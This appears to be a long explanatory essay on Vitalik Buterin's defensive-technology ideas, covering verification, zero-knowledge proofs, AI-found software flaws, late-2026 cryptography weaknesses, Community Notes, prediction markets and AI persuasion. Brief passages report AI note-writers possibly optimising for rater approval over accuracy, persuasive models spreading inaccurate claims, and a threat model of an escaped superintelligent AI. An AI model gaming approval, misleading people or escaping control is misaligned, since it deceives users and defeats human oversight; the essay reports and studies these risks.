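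Many phones also contain a trusted chip that stores secret keys and uses them to sign messages. The keys never leave the chip, so a thief who controls the rest of the phone can't copy them, but he may still trick the owner into approving the wrong payment. These chips can also replace passwords, which people forget and reveal to fake websites. However, owners have to trust the manufacturer, because hardly anyone can inspect a finished chip. Buterin is spending some of his own money on secure hardware and software that outsiders can check. His emergency plan for AI would also use chips that need signed permission to keep running.

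### What a proof about code leaves out

Formal verification covers every possible input to a program, while testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A programmer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program should do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code meets it. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines for about 9,000 lines of code, which helps explain why so little software is formally verified. AI should greatly reduce the work, since it can now write long proofs that computers check.

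A verified program can still be insecure if its specification is wrong. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. This mistake is easy to see, but a web browser would need an enormous specification, and some of what users want from it, such as not being misled, has no obvious mathematical form.

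A specification can also be correct but omit something important. Researchers had proved that the procedure for joining a protected Wi-Fi network was secure, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a serious flaw in it. The proofs were correct but didn't cover the moment when a device installs its key.

Proofs also rest on assumptions about the world outside the code. The original seL4 proof assumed that the processor worked as described, and it did not cover secrets that leak through the time a calculation takes. A proof about encryption software usually shows that the code performs the right calculation, but not whether an attacker could find a mathematical shortcut to break the encryption.

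### Proving citizenship without giving a name

Zero-knowledge proofs more often concern facts about people or data than the correctness of programs. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced them in the 1980s. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker, a dishonest one must almost always fail, and the checker must learn nothing except that the statement is true. Cryptographers define the last condition precisely by requiring that the checker could have produced a convincing imitation of the whole exchange without the prover's help.

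In the simplest versions, the checker sends random challenges that a cheater can answer correctly only half the time. After 20 challenges, a cheater's chance of passing them all is 1/2^20, or about one in a million. Newer versions replace this exchange with a single short message that anyone can check.

Buterin suggests using such a proof to show that someone is a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen they are. Suppose an organization wants to poll Portuguese citizens, with one vote each, and Ana wants to take part anonymously.

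1. When Portugal issued Ana's passport, it stored her details on the chip with a digital signature. Only the government can make this signature, but anyone can check it.
2. Ana's phone reads the chip and combines the signed record with the name of the poll to calculate a number, *N*. The same passport and poll always give the same *N*, and the organizers can't work backward from *N* to the passport.
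3. The phone produces a proof of one statement: Ana has a record with a valid Portuguese signature that lists her as a citizen, and *N* comes from that record and this poll.
4. The organizers' computer checks the proof and looks for *N* in its list of votes. If *N* is new, it counts the vote and adds *N* to the list.

The organizers learn that one more Portuguese citizen has voted, but not Ana's name, age or passport number. If she tries to vote twice, her phone produces the same *N* and the computer rejects it. She would have a different *N* in another poll, so nobody could use the numbers to connect her votes across polls.

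This simple design does not hide Ana's vote from her own government. Portugal knows what it put on each chip, so if it kept the records, it could calculate every citizen's *N* and look up how they voted. A better design would let Ana register a secret of her own once and calculate *N* from it. The government might see that she had registered, but not how she voted.

Cryptography can't solve some other problems. A government can issue passports to people who don't exist, and a proof can't show whether someone is coercing a voter. A zero-knowledge passport lets people prove their citizenship without revealing their names, but it still relies on a central authority to decide who is a citizen.

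### What blockchains protect against

Blockchains protect people from the power of a bank or an online platform to freeze an account or change its rules. Thousands of computers keep the same records and reject changes that break the agreed rules, so no single operator can shut someone out. Buterin also thinks blockchains can help against spam. If a website asks each newcomer to lock up a deposit of $1, an honest user hardly notices, but a spammer with a million fake accounts has to tie up $1 million. The site doesn't need to identify anyone, although a larger deposit would exclude poorer users.

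With no operator, there is also nobody to reverse a theft or reset a lost password. Buterin's remedy is a social recovery wallet, whose owner chooses several friends or institutions to help replace a lost key. If the wallet requires three out of five of them to agree, no single helper can steal the money, and the owner can still recover the wallet after losing touch with two.

These tools are meant to keep life online private. Buterin took this hope from the economist David Friedman, who predicted that cryptography would protect privacy online even as governments watched the physical world more and more closely. In 2023, Buterin already doubted that this would happen by itself. Websites had begun to require visitors to log in, and many blocked services that hide a user's location.

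### More flaws found than fixed

Buterin expects AI to help defenders find flaws in their software before attackers do. Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November 2026, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, and the security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase over 2025 to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

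A rising total is partly good news, because defenders know about the flaws that have been recorded. VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws exploited by attackers has stayed near 1.4 percent. But because the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has about doubled too, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to roughly 1,400 so far in 2026. The 2026 figure could still grow as attackers start to exploit recently discovered flaws.

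Repairs have fallen far behind discoveries. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that a critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4 percent of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some reports may be too recent to have been acted on, but a maintainer still has to understand each one, write a repair and make sure it doesn't break anything else.

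A software fix protects nobody until people install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) studies the slowest to do so, "trailing-edge" organizations that depend on old software and have few security staff. It cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the previous year.

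Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect has often been a reasonable gamble. There were always plenty of vulnerable companies, but an attack took skilled labor at almost every stage, trained attackers were scarce, and criminals risked prison. If an attack costs $5,000 in labor and has a 2 percent chance of bringing in $100,000, its expected return is only $2,000, so a rational criminal leaves the company alone. If AI reduces the cost to $500, the same company becomes worth attacking, even though its security is no worse.

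They also expect AI to help attackers exploit new flaws sooner. If so, a company that catches up with today's best defenders will still be too slow. The 2026 figures fit this forecast but support it only weakly, because they count exploited flaws and not attacks on slow organizations.

The gap between companies helps explain how Buterin's hope can be right and still leave many people exposed. Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a database program used in a huge number of devices, and fixed it before the faulty version reached the public. This is very close to what Buterin described to 80,000 Hours, where developers use AI to remove flaws before they publish their software. But, as in the earlier toy model, better searching does little for a defender who leaves known flaws unfixed, such as a hospital running software that nobody has updated in years.

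Organizations like this need protection that doesn't depend on their efforts, such as software that updates itself and runs in a sandbox from the start. But automatic updates conflict with Buterin's wish to spread power, because a company that can repair millions of computers overnight can also disable them. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Companies can reduce the danger by releasing updates in stages and letting outsiders confirm that everyone receives the same version.

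### The cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026

The mathematical advantage that encryption gives defenders is less certain than it looks. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely and sign documents online, depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, and nobody has proved that they are. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warned in September that AI might break these assumptions.

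A shortcut could be harmless or disastrous, depending on how many steps it saves. A common type of key, based on a 256-bit elliptic curve, should take about 2^128 steps to break with the best published methods. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need around ten trillion years. If someone found a way to do it in 2^80 steps, the same computer would need two weeks. Cryptographers may call a system "broken" after a much smaller improvement, even though breaking it in practice is still far beyond any attacker.

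In late 2026 AI companies reported two sets of results, which many people confused. Anthropic published the first on November 30. Unreleased versions of its Claude models had found a faster way for a quantum computer to solve some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The method is faster than existing ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and it is slower for real keys. But *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind of mathematics both standards rely on.

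The second set is still secret. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call for faster replacement of that cryptography.

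Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the new standards and are unrelated to the November papers. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* that neither the companies nor the government has said which systems are affected, or whether the discoveries break them or only weaken them.

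*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several attempts by outsiders to work out the answer from what officials advised people to replace. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also thinks exploiting the weakness doesn't require a quantum computer, since no quantum method would be urgent without a much better machine to run it on. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem affects anything using elliptic curves or RSA, the other main type of public-key cryptography.

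Others read the same advisories more calmly. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, described the matter as a strategic priority and not an emergency. Valsorda's reasoning is careful, and Google and Mozilla announced on December 3 that they would stop using P-256, one of the curves he named. But his conclusion is still an inference, and it can't show how large the weakness is.

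### Replacing the old cryptography

Post-quantum cryptography uses mathematical problems that researchers believe even a quantum computer couldn't solve. The US standards agency, NIST, began an open international competition for it in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. The quantum computers cryptographers worried about still don't exist, but the new cryptography turned out to be useful against a danger from AI. This is a good example of d/acc's recommendation to have defenses ready before an attack.

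Quantum-resistant encryption will help only those who install it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their migration to take several more years, but now plan to finish by the first half of 2027. The operators of US national security systems already faced a deadline of January 1, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Slow organizations may take much longer, because old public-key methods are built into websites, payment terminals and industrial machines whose owners may not know which methods they use.

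Rushing the upgrade is also risky. Soghoian fears a repeat of the Y2K upgrade without its years of planning and testing, and warns that important systems could fail during the change. The NSA also advises organizations to build systems that let them replace one algorithm with another without redesigning everything. Anthropic's November papers strengthen that advice, since they give a modest reason to think the new standards might eventually need replacing too.

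Late migration is worse for secrets than for signatures. A forged signature is useful only while people still accept signatures of the old kind. But a spy can record an encrypted message now and read it once the encryption fails, and no later update can protect that copy. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting messages for this purpose. The mathematician Michele Mosca calculates how long the old encryption must last by adding the time data must stay private to the time migration takes. If medical records must stay private for ten years and a hospital needs three years to change its encryption, the old encryption must last thirteen years, because the hospital will still be using it at the end of the third year.

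### Buterin's own network

Ethereum is an example of how such a weakness could spread through the tools Buterin recommends. On December 6 he warned that BLS12-381, the elliptic curve used for signatures by the computers that approve Ethereum's transactions, was "no longer comfortably safe". He thought a national government might be able to break it. But according to *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network’s Cryptography Is ‘No Longer Comfortably Safe’* (Torpey, 2026), he based this on rumors from people whose earlier tips had proved right, not on any published attack.

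Halvorsen (2026) reports in *Buterin: Ethereum Validator Crypto No Longer Comfortably Safe* that the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the network's development, has given a stronger warning about a second curve, BN254. It called the curve insecure and told Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money. Tornado Cash uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide which deposits and withdrawals are linked, and many other Ethereum applications use proofs built on the same curve. If someone could forge these proofs, the guarantee that a dishonest prover almost always fails would no longer hold. Ana's poll would have the same problem if its proofs used a weak curve, or if someone learned to forge Portugal's signature.

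Replacing cryptography is especially hard without a central operator. A bank can give every customer a new key, but on a blockchain the owners generally have to move their own money to a safer kind of account. Some may already be doing so. On December 3 somebody transferred 200 bitcoins to safer kinds of address from four wallets untouched since 2009, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes. Owners who have died or lost their keys can't move their money, so the other users would have to choose between leaving it open to theft and agreeing to freeze it. Blockchains were supposed to make such collective decisions over other people's property unnecessary.

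### Who should know about a weakness

From the first day, Buterin criticized how the companies and the government communicated. On December 6 he complained that nobody with direct knowledge was "willing to come out and say useful things directly". He co-founded a network that protects billions of dollars, yet he had to judge its safety from rumors when he issued his own warning.

Goldwasser, whose early work made zero-knowledge proofs possible, worried mainly about a different danger. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, 2026), she supported careful disclosure and close coordination between companies, security agencies and researchers, particularly when defenders need time to prepare. But she opposed slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies.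 She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

The companies cited Goldwasser in their joint statement and took much the same position. They want to keep testing their models' ability to break codes so that defenders learn about weaknesses early. They have restricted access to their findings, will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and consulted the government on what to reveal and when. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

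Buterin's complaint is therefore about how much the public should hear, and Goldwasser's argument is about whether the research should continue, so a person could agree with both. The companies have a strong case for keeping their methods secret, because publishing them before people have changed their systems would help attackers most. Their case for refusing to name the affected systems is weaker. Naming them would show rival researchers where to look, but those researchers already had a good idea from Valsorda's analysis and Google's and Mozilla's decisions. It would also help small companies that can't replace everything at once decide what to replace first.

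Secrecy also gives an advantage to those who receive private briefings, as Cloudflare did and most website operators did not. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke. He also asks whether the NSA, which employs many mathematicians, already knew about the weaknesses and was exploiting them. He offers no evidence that it did, but the possibility is a good reason not to leave disclosure decisions entirely to an agency that also breaks codes. An independent group of cryptographers could examine such findings and publish the names of affected systems and a deadline for replacing them, without revealing how to attack those systems. Anthropic had already shown its November papers to outside cryptographers before publication, and they released their own assessment of the risk the same day.

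## Information defense and tools for coordination

Buterin uses "info defense" for the many public disputes in which people share no test for who is right. In cryptography, by contrast, an independent group of experts could judge whether a code is weak because they agree on what it means to break one. Buterin's favorite tools for info defense collect judgments from people who disagree with one another, so nobody has to appoint an authority on what is true.

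### The case against central fact-checking

In his 2025 essay, Buterin objects to an elite that "decides what is true, false, good or evil on behalf of everyone". One reason is that such an authority may be wrong. In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced on social media, under the heading "FACT", that Covid was not airborne. A platform that enforced this claim would have suppressed the scientists who turned out to be right. Another is that such an authority would be very useful to anyone who wanted to silence critics, and its founders can't choose who will eventually control it.

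Central fact-checking also has practical problems, because many people don't trust it and it is slow. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which about 70 percent of Republicans thought fact-checkers would favor one side. During the 2022 US midterm elections, the median fact-check appeared four days after the misleading story, according to research cited in *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026).

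The Covid example supports Buterin's argument less than it first seems to. Volunteers checking claims in March 2020 would have looked for authoritative sources, and most of those agreed with the World Health Organization. Volunteers also rely on professional fact-checkers and often cite their articles. *Fact-checking or Community Notes?*, from Princeton's CITP, calls the two approaches complementary. Buterin's case against giving one body the final word is strong, but his case against paying people to check facts is much weaker.

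### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes lets volunteers on X propose short explanations, usually with sources, to appear under misleading posts. Twitter, as X was then called, began testing it in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and an open-source algorithm uses the ratings to select which notes the public sees. The program's makers said in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that Covid was a good test because they wanted notes that people who normally disagree would find helpful.

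Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, published the formula at the center of the algorithm. It predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the general average, *i*ᵤ is the rater's generosity and *i*ₙ is the note's own helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint score by the note's, which raises the predicted rating if the scores have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The algorithm uses only the ratings, with no labels for who is on the left or right. It finds the scores that best reproduce those ratings, and the main division it finds resembles the political one. X shows a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and the note passes some further checks.

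Suppose 80 percent of raters are in one camp, with a viewpoint score of +1, and 20 percent are in the other, with a score of −1. All raters are equally generous, so *i*ᵤ is zero. μ is 0.18. The larger camp likes note A, and both camps moderately like note B.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger camp finds it helpful | 90% | 65% |
| Smaller camp finds it helpful | 20% | 65% |
| Result of a plain vote | 76% | 65% |
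| Midpoint between the camps | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Note's own term (midpoint minus 0.18) | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Note A wins a plain vote, since 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 is 76. But in the model, a viewpoint score of 0.35 can account for its ratings, because 0.55 + 0.35 gives the larger camp's 0.90 and 0.55 − 0.35 gives the smaller camp's 0.20. Note A's remaining term is 0.37, just below the threshold. Note B has a viewpoint score of zero and a term of 0.47, so X can show it.

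The example works because the zero of the viewpoint scale is midway between the camps. If it were at the average rater, the larger camp would have more weight and note A would win again. The algorithm discourages this by penalizing large note terms five times as heavily as large viewpoint scores, so it explains the ratings by viewpoint as far as it can before using the note terms.

The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. After ten ratings, note B would score only about 0.25, and it would need 52 ratings of the same quality to reach 0.40. This protects readers from notes that a few friends have approved, but it also keeps many other notes from qualifying. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had passed the main model's other tests but scored too low, and found that a third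 would have qualified if they had kept receiving similar ratings. Among those old enough to judge, 44 percent got no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

### What notes do to sharing

In Twitter's own randomized tests, users who could see notes on posts were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet those posts than users who couldn't. In a survey of Twitter users, Wojcik and colleagues also found that notes chosen by the algorithm made people about 26 percent less likely to agree with a misleading claim. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

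*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) is the best study of real posts. It covers 40,078 posts from spring 2023, of which 6,757 received a public note. It compares each post that received a note with a weighted average of posts that had been spreading in the same way but never got one. After a note appeared, reposts were 46 percent lower than expected and views 13.5 percent lower. Over a post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6 and 5.5 percent. The repost figures imply that about three-quarters of reposts had already happened when the note appeared.

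The University of Rochester reports that people were 32 percent more likely to delete their post if it had a public note than if only contributors could see the note.

The 2024 study *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that introducing the program significantly reduced engagement with misleading posts across the platform, and suggests that notes may come too late. This doesn't contradict Slaughter and colleagues, because a note can slow the spread of the post it appears on even if most misleading posts get no note, or get one after most people have seen them.

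According to Laprevotte, X publishes 9 percent of proposed notes, with an average delay of 26 hours after the post. Delays vary a lot, since *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that half of the successful notes won approval within 6.2 hours of being written. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median wait of 10.4 hours for someone to write the first note and another 7.2 hours for a verdict, and 88 percent of notes never got enough votes for one. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30 percent of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes on politics and health did so more often.

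Better rules for publishing notes can help a little. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its ratings are stronger, on eight measures, than those of several notes X has already published. On past data, this rule would have published about 36,000 more notes. But notes that both systems publish would typically have appeared less than an hour sooner.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes. Li and Bakker (2026) field-tested their own program in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Over three months, the program searched the web and X for evidence and published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The comparison used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people, all of whom could see which notes came from AI.

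Raters near the political center scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human notes on a 100-point scale. Left-leaning raters favored the AI notes by nearly as much, but right-leaning raters favored them by only about one point. The human notes were still shown to the public more often (18 percent versus 13 percent), probably because they usually appeared earlier and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker included only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores.

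X's own program has since become the largest writer of notes on the platform. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the program wrote 41 percent of proposed notes in June 2026 and 52 percent of those the public saw. On 42 percent of posts with a public note, no human had proposed one. The number of notes reaching the public each day rose 86 percent in the year after AI writers arrived.

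AI cannot speed up the human ratings, which are now the scarce resource. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), proposed notes grew by 59 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35 percent. Total ratings therefore grew by only about 3 percent. To save raters' time, X's program withdraws its own notes when they seem likely to fail, after as few as three ratings.

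People still decide which notes appear, and this fits Buterin's idea of AI as a tool. But the company behind X trained one of the program's models on what raters had found helpful. Such a model could learn to write notes that please raters without being more accurate. Neither study shows whether this happens, because both measure approval rather than accuracy.

### Agreement is not truth

The formula does not measure whether a note is true. If note A in the example is accurate and note B is a half-truth, the algorithm still selects note B. It can therefore publish an error that both camps believe, or withhold a fact that one camp rejects.

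The first kind seems uncommon, at least where good sources exist. Matthew Allen and colleagues checked a sample of public notes about Covid vaccines in 2024 and judged about 97 percent of them entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favorable test, though, because a rater can look up the medical evidence. There is much less evidence about notes on subjects where reliable sources are missing or the experts are mistaken.

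The bigger problem is that many notes are not shown. Alex Mahadevan, who teaches media literacy, told Poynter (2023) that 60 percent of the most-rated notes were not public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election that had accurate notes, and found that X had not shown the notes on 209 of them. The group chose the posts and judged the accuracy itself, but its result is what we would expect from the formula. Community Notes is therefore better at avoiding false corrections than at showing true ones.

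This also makes it easier to hide a true note than to publish a false one, because a note needs support from both camps and an attacker only has to make it look divisive to hide it. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress the notes they targeted. Other research he cites found that accounts could build up a false record of agreeing across party lines and then exploit it. X removes raters whose judgments often differ from the final result, which stops crude attacks but may also remove honest people with unusual views.

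The platform's owner could also capture the system. In February 2025 Elon Musk, who controls X, complained that governments and traditional media were "increasingly" gaming Community Notes. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the calculation and notice if the company favors someone, but they can't stop it from changing the rules. Meta replaced its professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar program in 2025. Laprevotte describes Meta's version as closed-source, so outsiders can't check it.

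Buterin suggested in 2023 that something like Community Notes could be built into web browsers and cover the whole internet. This would reduce the power of any single platform. But it would need far more raters, and X already can't find enough for its own site.

### Finding shared statements with pol.is

Pol.is, which is older than Community Notes, applies a similar idea to group decisions. Participants write short statements, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to one another, which removes much of the reward for insults. The software places people who vote alike close together on a map, divides them into groups, and looks for statements that every group supports.

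One of its measures multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. A statement with note A's support would score 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, while one with note B's would score 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42. Group size doesn't affect the score, so a majority can't win by recruiting more supporters. But someone who creates enough fake accounts to form a new group could block almost any statement.

The best-known use was in Taiwan in 2015, when civic technologists and the government ran a consultation called vTaiwan on how to regulate Uber. Participants formed two camps, one broadly for Uber and one against it. Over four weeks they wrote and voted on statements that might appeal to both. About 95 percent agreed with one statement, that the government should use the opportunity to make ordinary taxis as good as Uber. The government drew on the results when it wrote new rules for app-based taxis. The dispute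 continued, and Uber suspended its service in early 2017 after heavy fines, then returned two months later using licensed rental companies.

By 2018 vTaiwan had handled 26 issues, and about 80 percent had led to government action, according to Chris Horton in *MIT Technology Review*. But ministries chose which issues to bring and didn't have to follow the results, and nobody knows how many of these decisions they would have made anyway. The participants were also volunteers who were comfortable online, so a statement with 95 percent support on pol.is might have much less among the public.

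A newer tool that does part of the same job has better evidence behind it. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on British political questions, in experiments with more than 5,000 people (*Science*, 2024). Small groups wrote down their opinions, and the AI drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their views were closer together afterward. The experiment shows that software can help people find common ground, but a mediator that drafts the compromise also has some power over its content.

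Agreement is a better goal here than in fact-checking. A town deciding where to put a bus stop needs a plan that people will accept, and there may be no correct answer. The risk is that the most popular statements are too vague to decide anything. Almost everyone can support "safe and fair" taxis while disagreeing about the price of a license.

### Prices as probabilities

A typical contract in a prediction market pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 60 cents, traders collectively treat the event as about 60 percent likely. Someone who thinks the true chance is 70 percent can expect to make 10 cents per contract, and her purchases push the price up. People with better information therefore have a reason to reveal it, and those who are confidently wrong lose money.

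Buterin values prediction markets because they show how much a piece of news matters while its outcome is still uncertain. He used one in November 2023 to follow Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI. In his story about a pandemic in 2042, a market shows a 60 percent chance of at least 10,000 cases, so people can see that this outbreak is more serious than the usual false alarms.

Prediction markets have a good but imperfect record on accuracy. Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from five US presidential elections, and the market was closer to the final result 74 percent of the time. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien replied that this comparison was unfair, because a poll measures opinion on the day and early leads tend to shrink. Once they adjusted for this, the polls did better than the market. Markets may be most useful where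 there are no polls. In 2015 Anna Dreber and colleagues asked researchers to bet on whether 41 psychology findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments, and the market correctly predicted about 71 percent of the results.

Rich traders can move prices, at least for a while. In a laboratory experiment by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, some traders received bonuses for pushing the price up, but the others expected this and traded against them, and the market stayed as accurate as before. But when Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi (2025) placed random bets in 817 online markets, they could still detect the effect on prices 60 days later, although it had faded. Markets with more traders were harder to move. This matters for Buterin's purposes because most questions of local or specialized interest attract few traders. He has suggested that AI traders could make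 up for the shortage, but if many of them run on the same model, they will share its mistakes.

It is also hard to tell whether a large bet reflects manipulation or knowledge. In the last two weeks of the 2012 US election, one trader placed about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney on the prediction market Intrade, and lost about $4 million. In 2024 a French trader bet tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump on Polymarket, another prediction market, and many observers suspected manipulation. But he had paid for his own polls, and he made about $85 million.

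Prediction markets also depend on an authority, because someone has to decide which bets won. Polymarket leaves disputed cases to a vote by holders of a digital token. In March 2025 they ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries had not signed one. A single holder reportedly controlled about a quarter of the votes. Markets therefore work best on questions with clear answers that everyone will accept, such as an election result or a count of cases, and worst on the disputes that most need info defense.

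A forecast can also change what it predicts. If a market predicts 10,000 infections and people respond by wearing masks, the outbreak may stay small. Traders who expect this will push the prediction down, and the public may then see less reason for masks. Separate markets on what would happen with and without precautions would be more useful, but each would have fewer traders.

### When AI does the persuading

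All of these tools rest on the assumption that people form their opinions mostly from one another in public. But a growing number of people now discuss politics and health privately with AI, and experiments show that these conversations can change their minds.

The largest study is by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain each talked with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them about one of 707 political issues. Special training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best, but changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive version moved opinions by about 16 points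 on a 100-point scale, and roughly 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate.

Hause Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters about 10 points.

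These numbers are probably higher than a campaign could achieve with the same models, because the participants had agreed to take part and most voters would not sit through a political argument with an AI. But models in late 2026 are much more capable, and people now consult AI for their own reasons, so a company could influence them without starting the conversation.

The same ability can correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (*Science*, 2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In a later study, Costello and colleagues removed a model's safeguards and told it to argue for conspiracy theories, and it raised belief about as much as the debunking version lowered it. The model became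 much worse at promoting conspiracies when they required it to use only accurate information, so truth has some advantage, but only if somebody makes the AI stick to it.

Community Notes offers little protection here, since nobody can attach a note to a private conversation. Buterin's 2042 story includes a more promising defense, an open-source AI assistant that runs on its owner's device. It could check a persuader's claims during the conversation, and the British experiment suggests that it would often find errors. But it would not catch a persuader who misled people by selecting true facts, and its owner would have to trust whoever had trained it.

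## What d/acc offers if superintelligence is only years away

Most of the defenses on Buterin's map are unfinished. For example, no AI assistant can yet reliably see through a skilled persuader. That matters more if superintelligence is five years away than if it is fifty. In January 2025 Buterin wrote that the most compelling argument against his first essay came from people who work on AI safety. They expected AI to match human abilities in about three years and to become superintelligent about three years after that. On that schedule there is no time to renovate the world's buildings and rewrite its software. Society would also have to slow down the dangerous work by passing strong regulations, which may upset powerful people.

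A related objection is that Buterin's evidence for optimism comes from problems that people survived long enough to fix. In 2023 he described a pattern in which one generation of technology causes a problem and the next fixes it. People repaired the ozone layer after damaging it, and Londoners breathed smog for generations before the air improved. If the first serious failure of a superintelligent AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to fix it.

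The first failure is more likely to be fatal if the escaped AI is far ahead of the systems that people still control. If extra computing power brings diminishing returns, the AI might be only somewhat more capable than those systems, and people with most of the computers and weapons could contain it. If the returns are steep, people may not get a second chance. We can't learn which is true from the history of smog and acid rain.

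### Why Buterin distrusts most AI rules

Buterin answered the objection by asking what regulation he would support in the "least convenient world", where the risk is high and superintelligence may be five years away. He began with reasons for caution, and his main example was SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required safety tests for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing model, and would have made developers liable if they took too little care.

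Many opponents called the bill a threat to open-source software. Buterin disagreed, because the thresholds exempted all but the most powerful models. He thought the bill's real weakness was that it fitted the AI of 2024 too closely. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million, a figure that covers the final training run but not the research that led up to it. Other developers were moving their spending from training a model to running it for longer on each question. A rule based on training costs would clearly have become outdated.

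His other concern was that governments usually exempt their armed forces, and companies that work closely with the military, from safety rules. Since he expects a catastrophe to come from a military, an ordinary AI law could fail to cover the most dangerous developers. He wanted measures that would stay useful as the technology changed and would be hard to write exemptions into.

### Making people pay for harm

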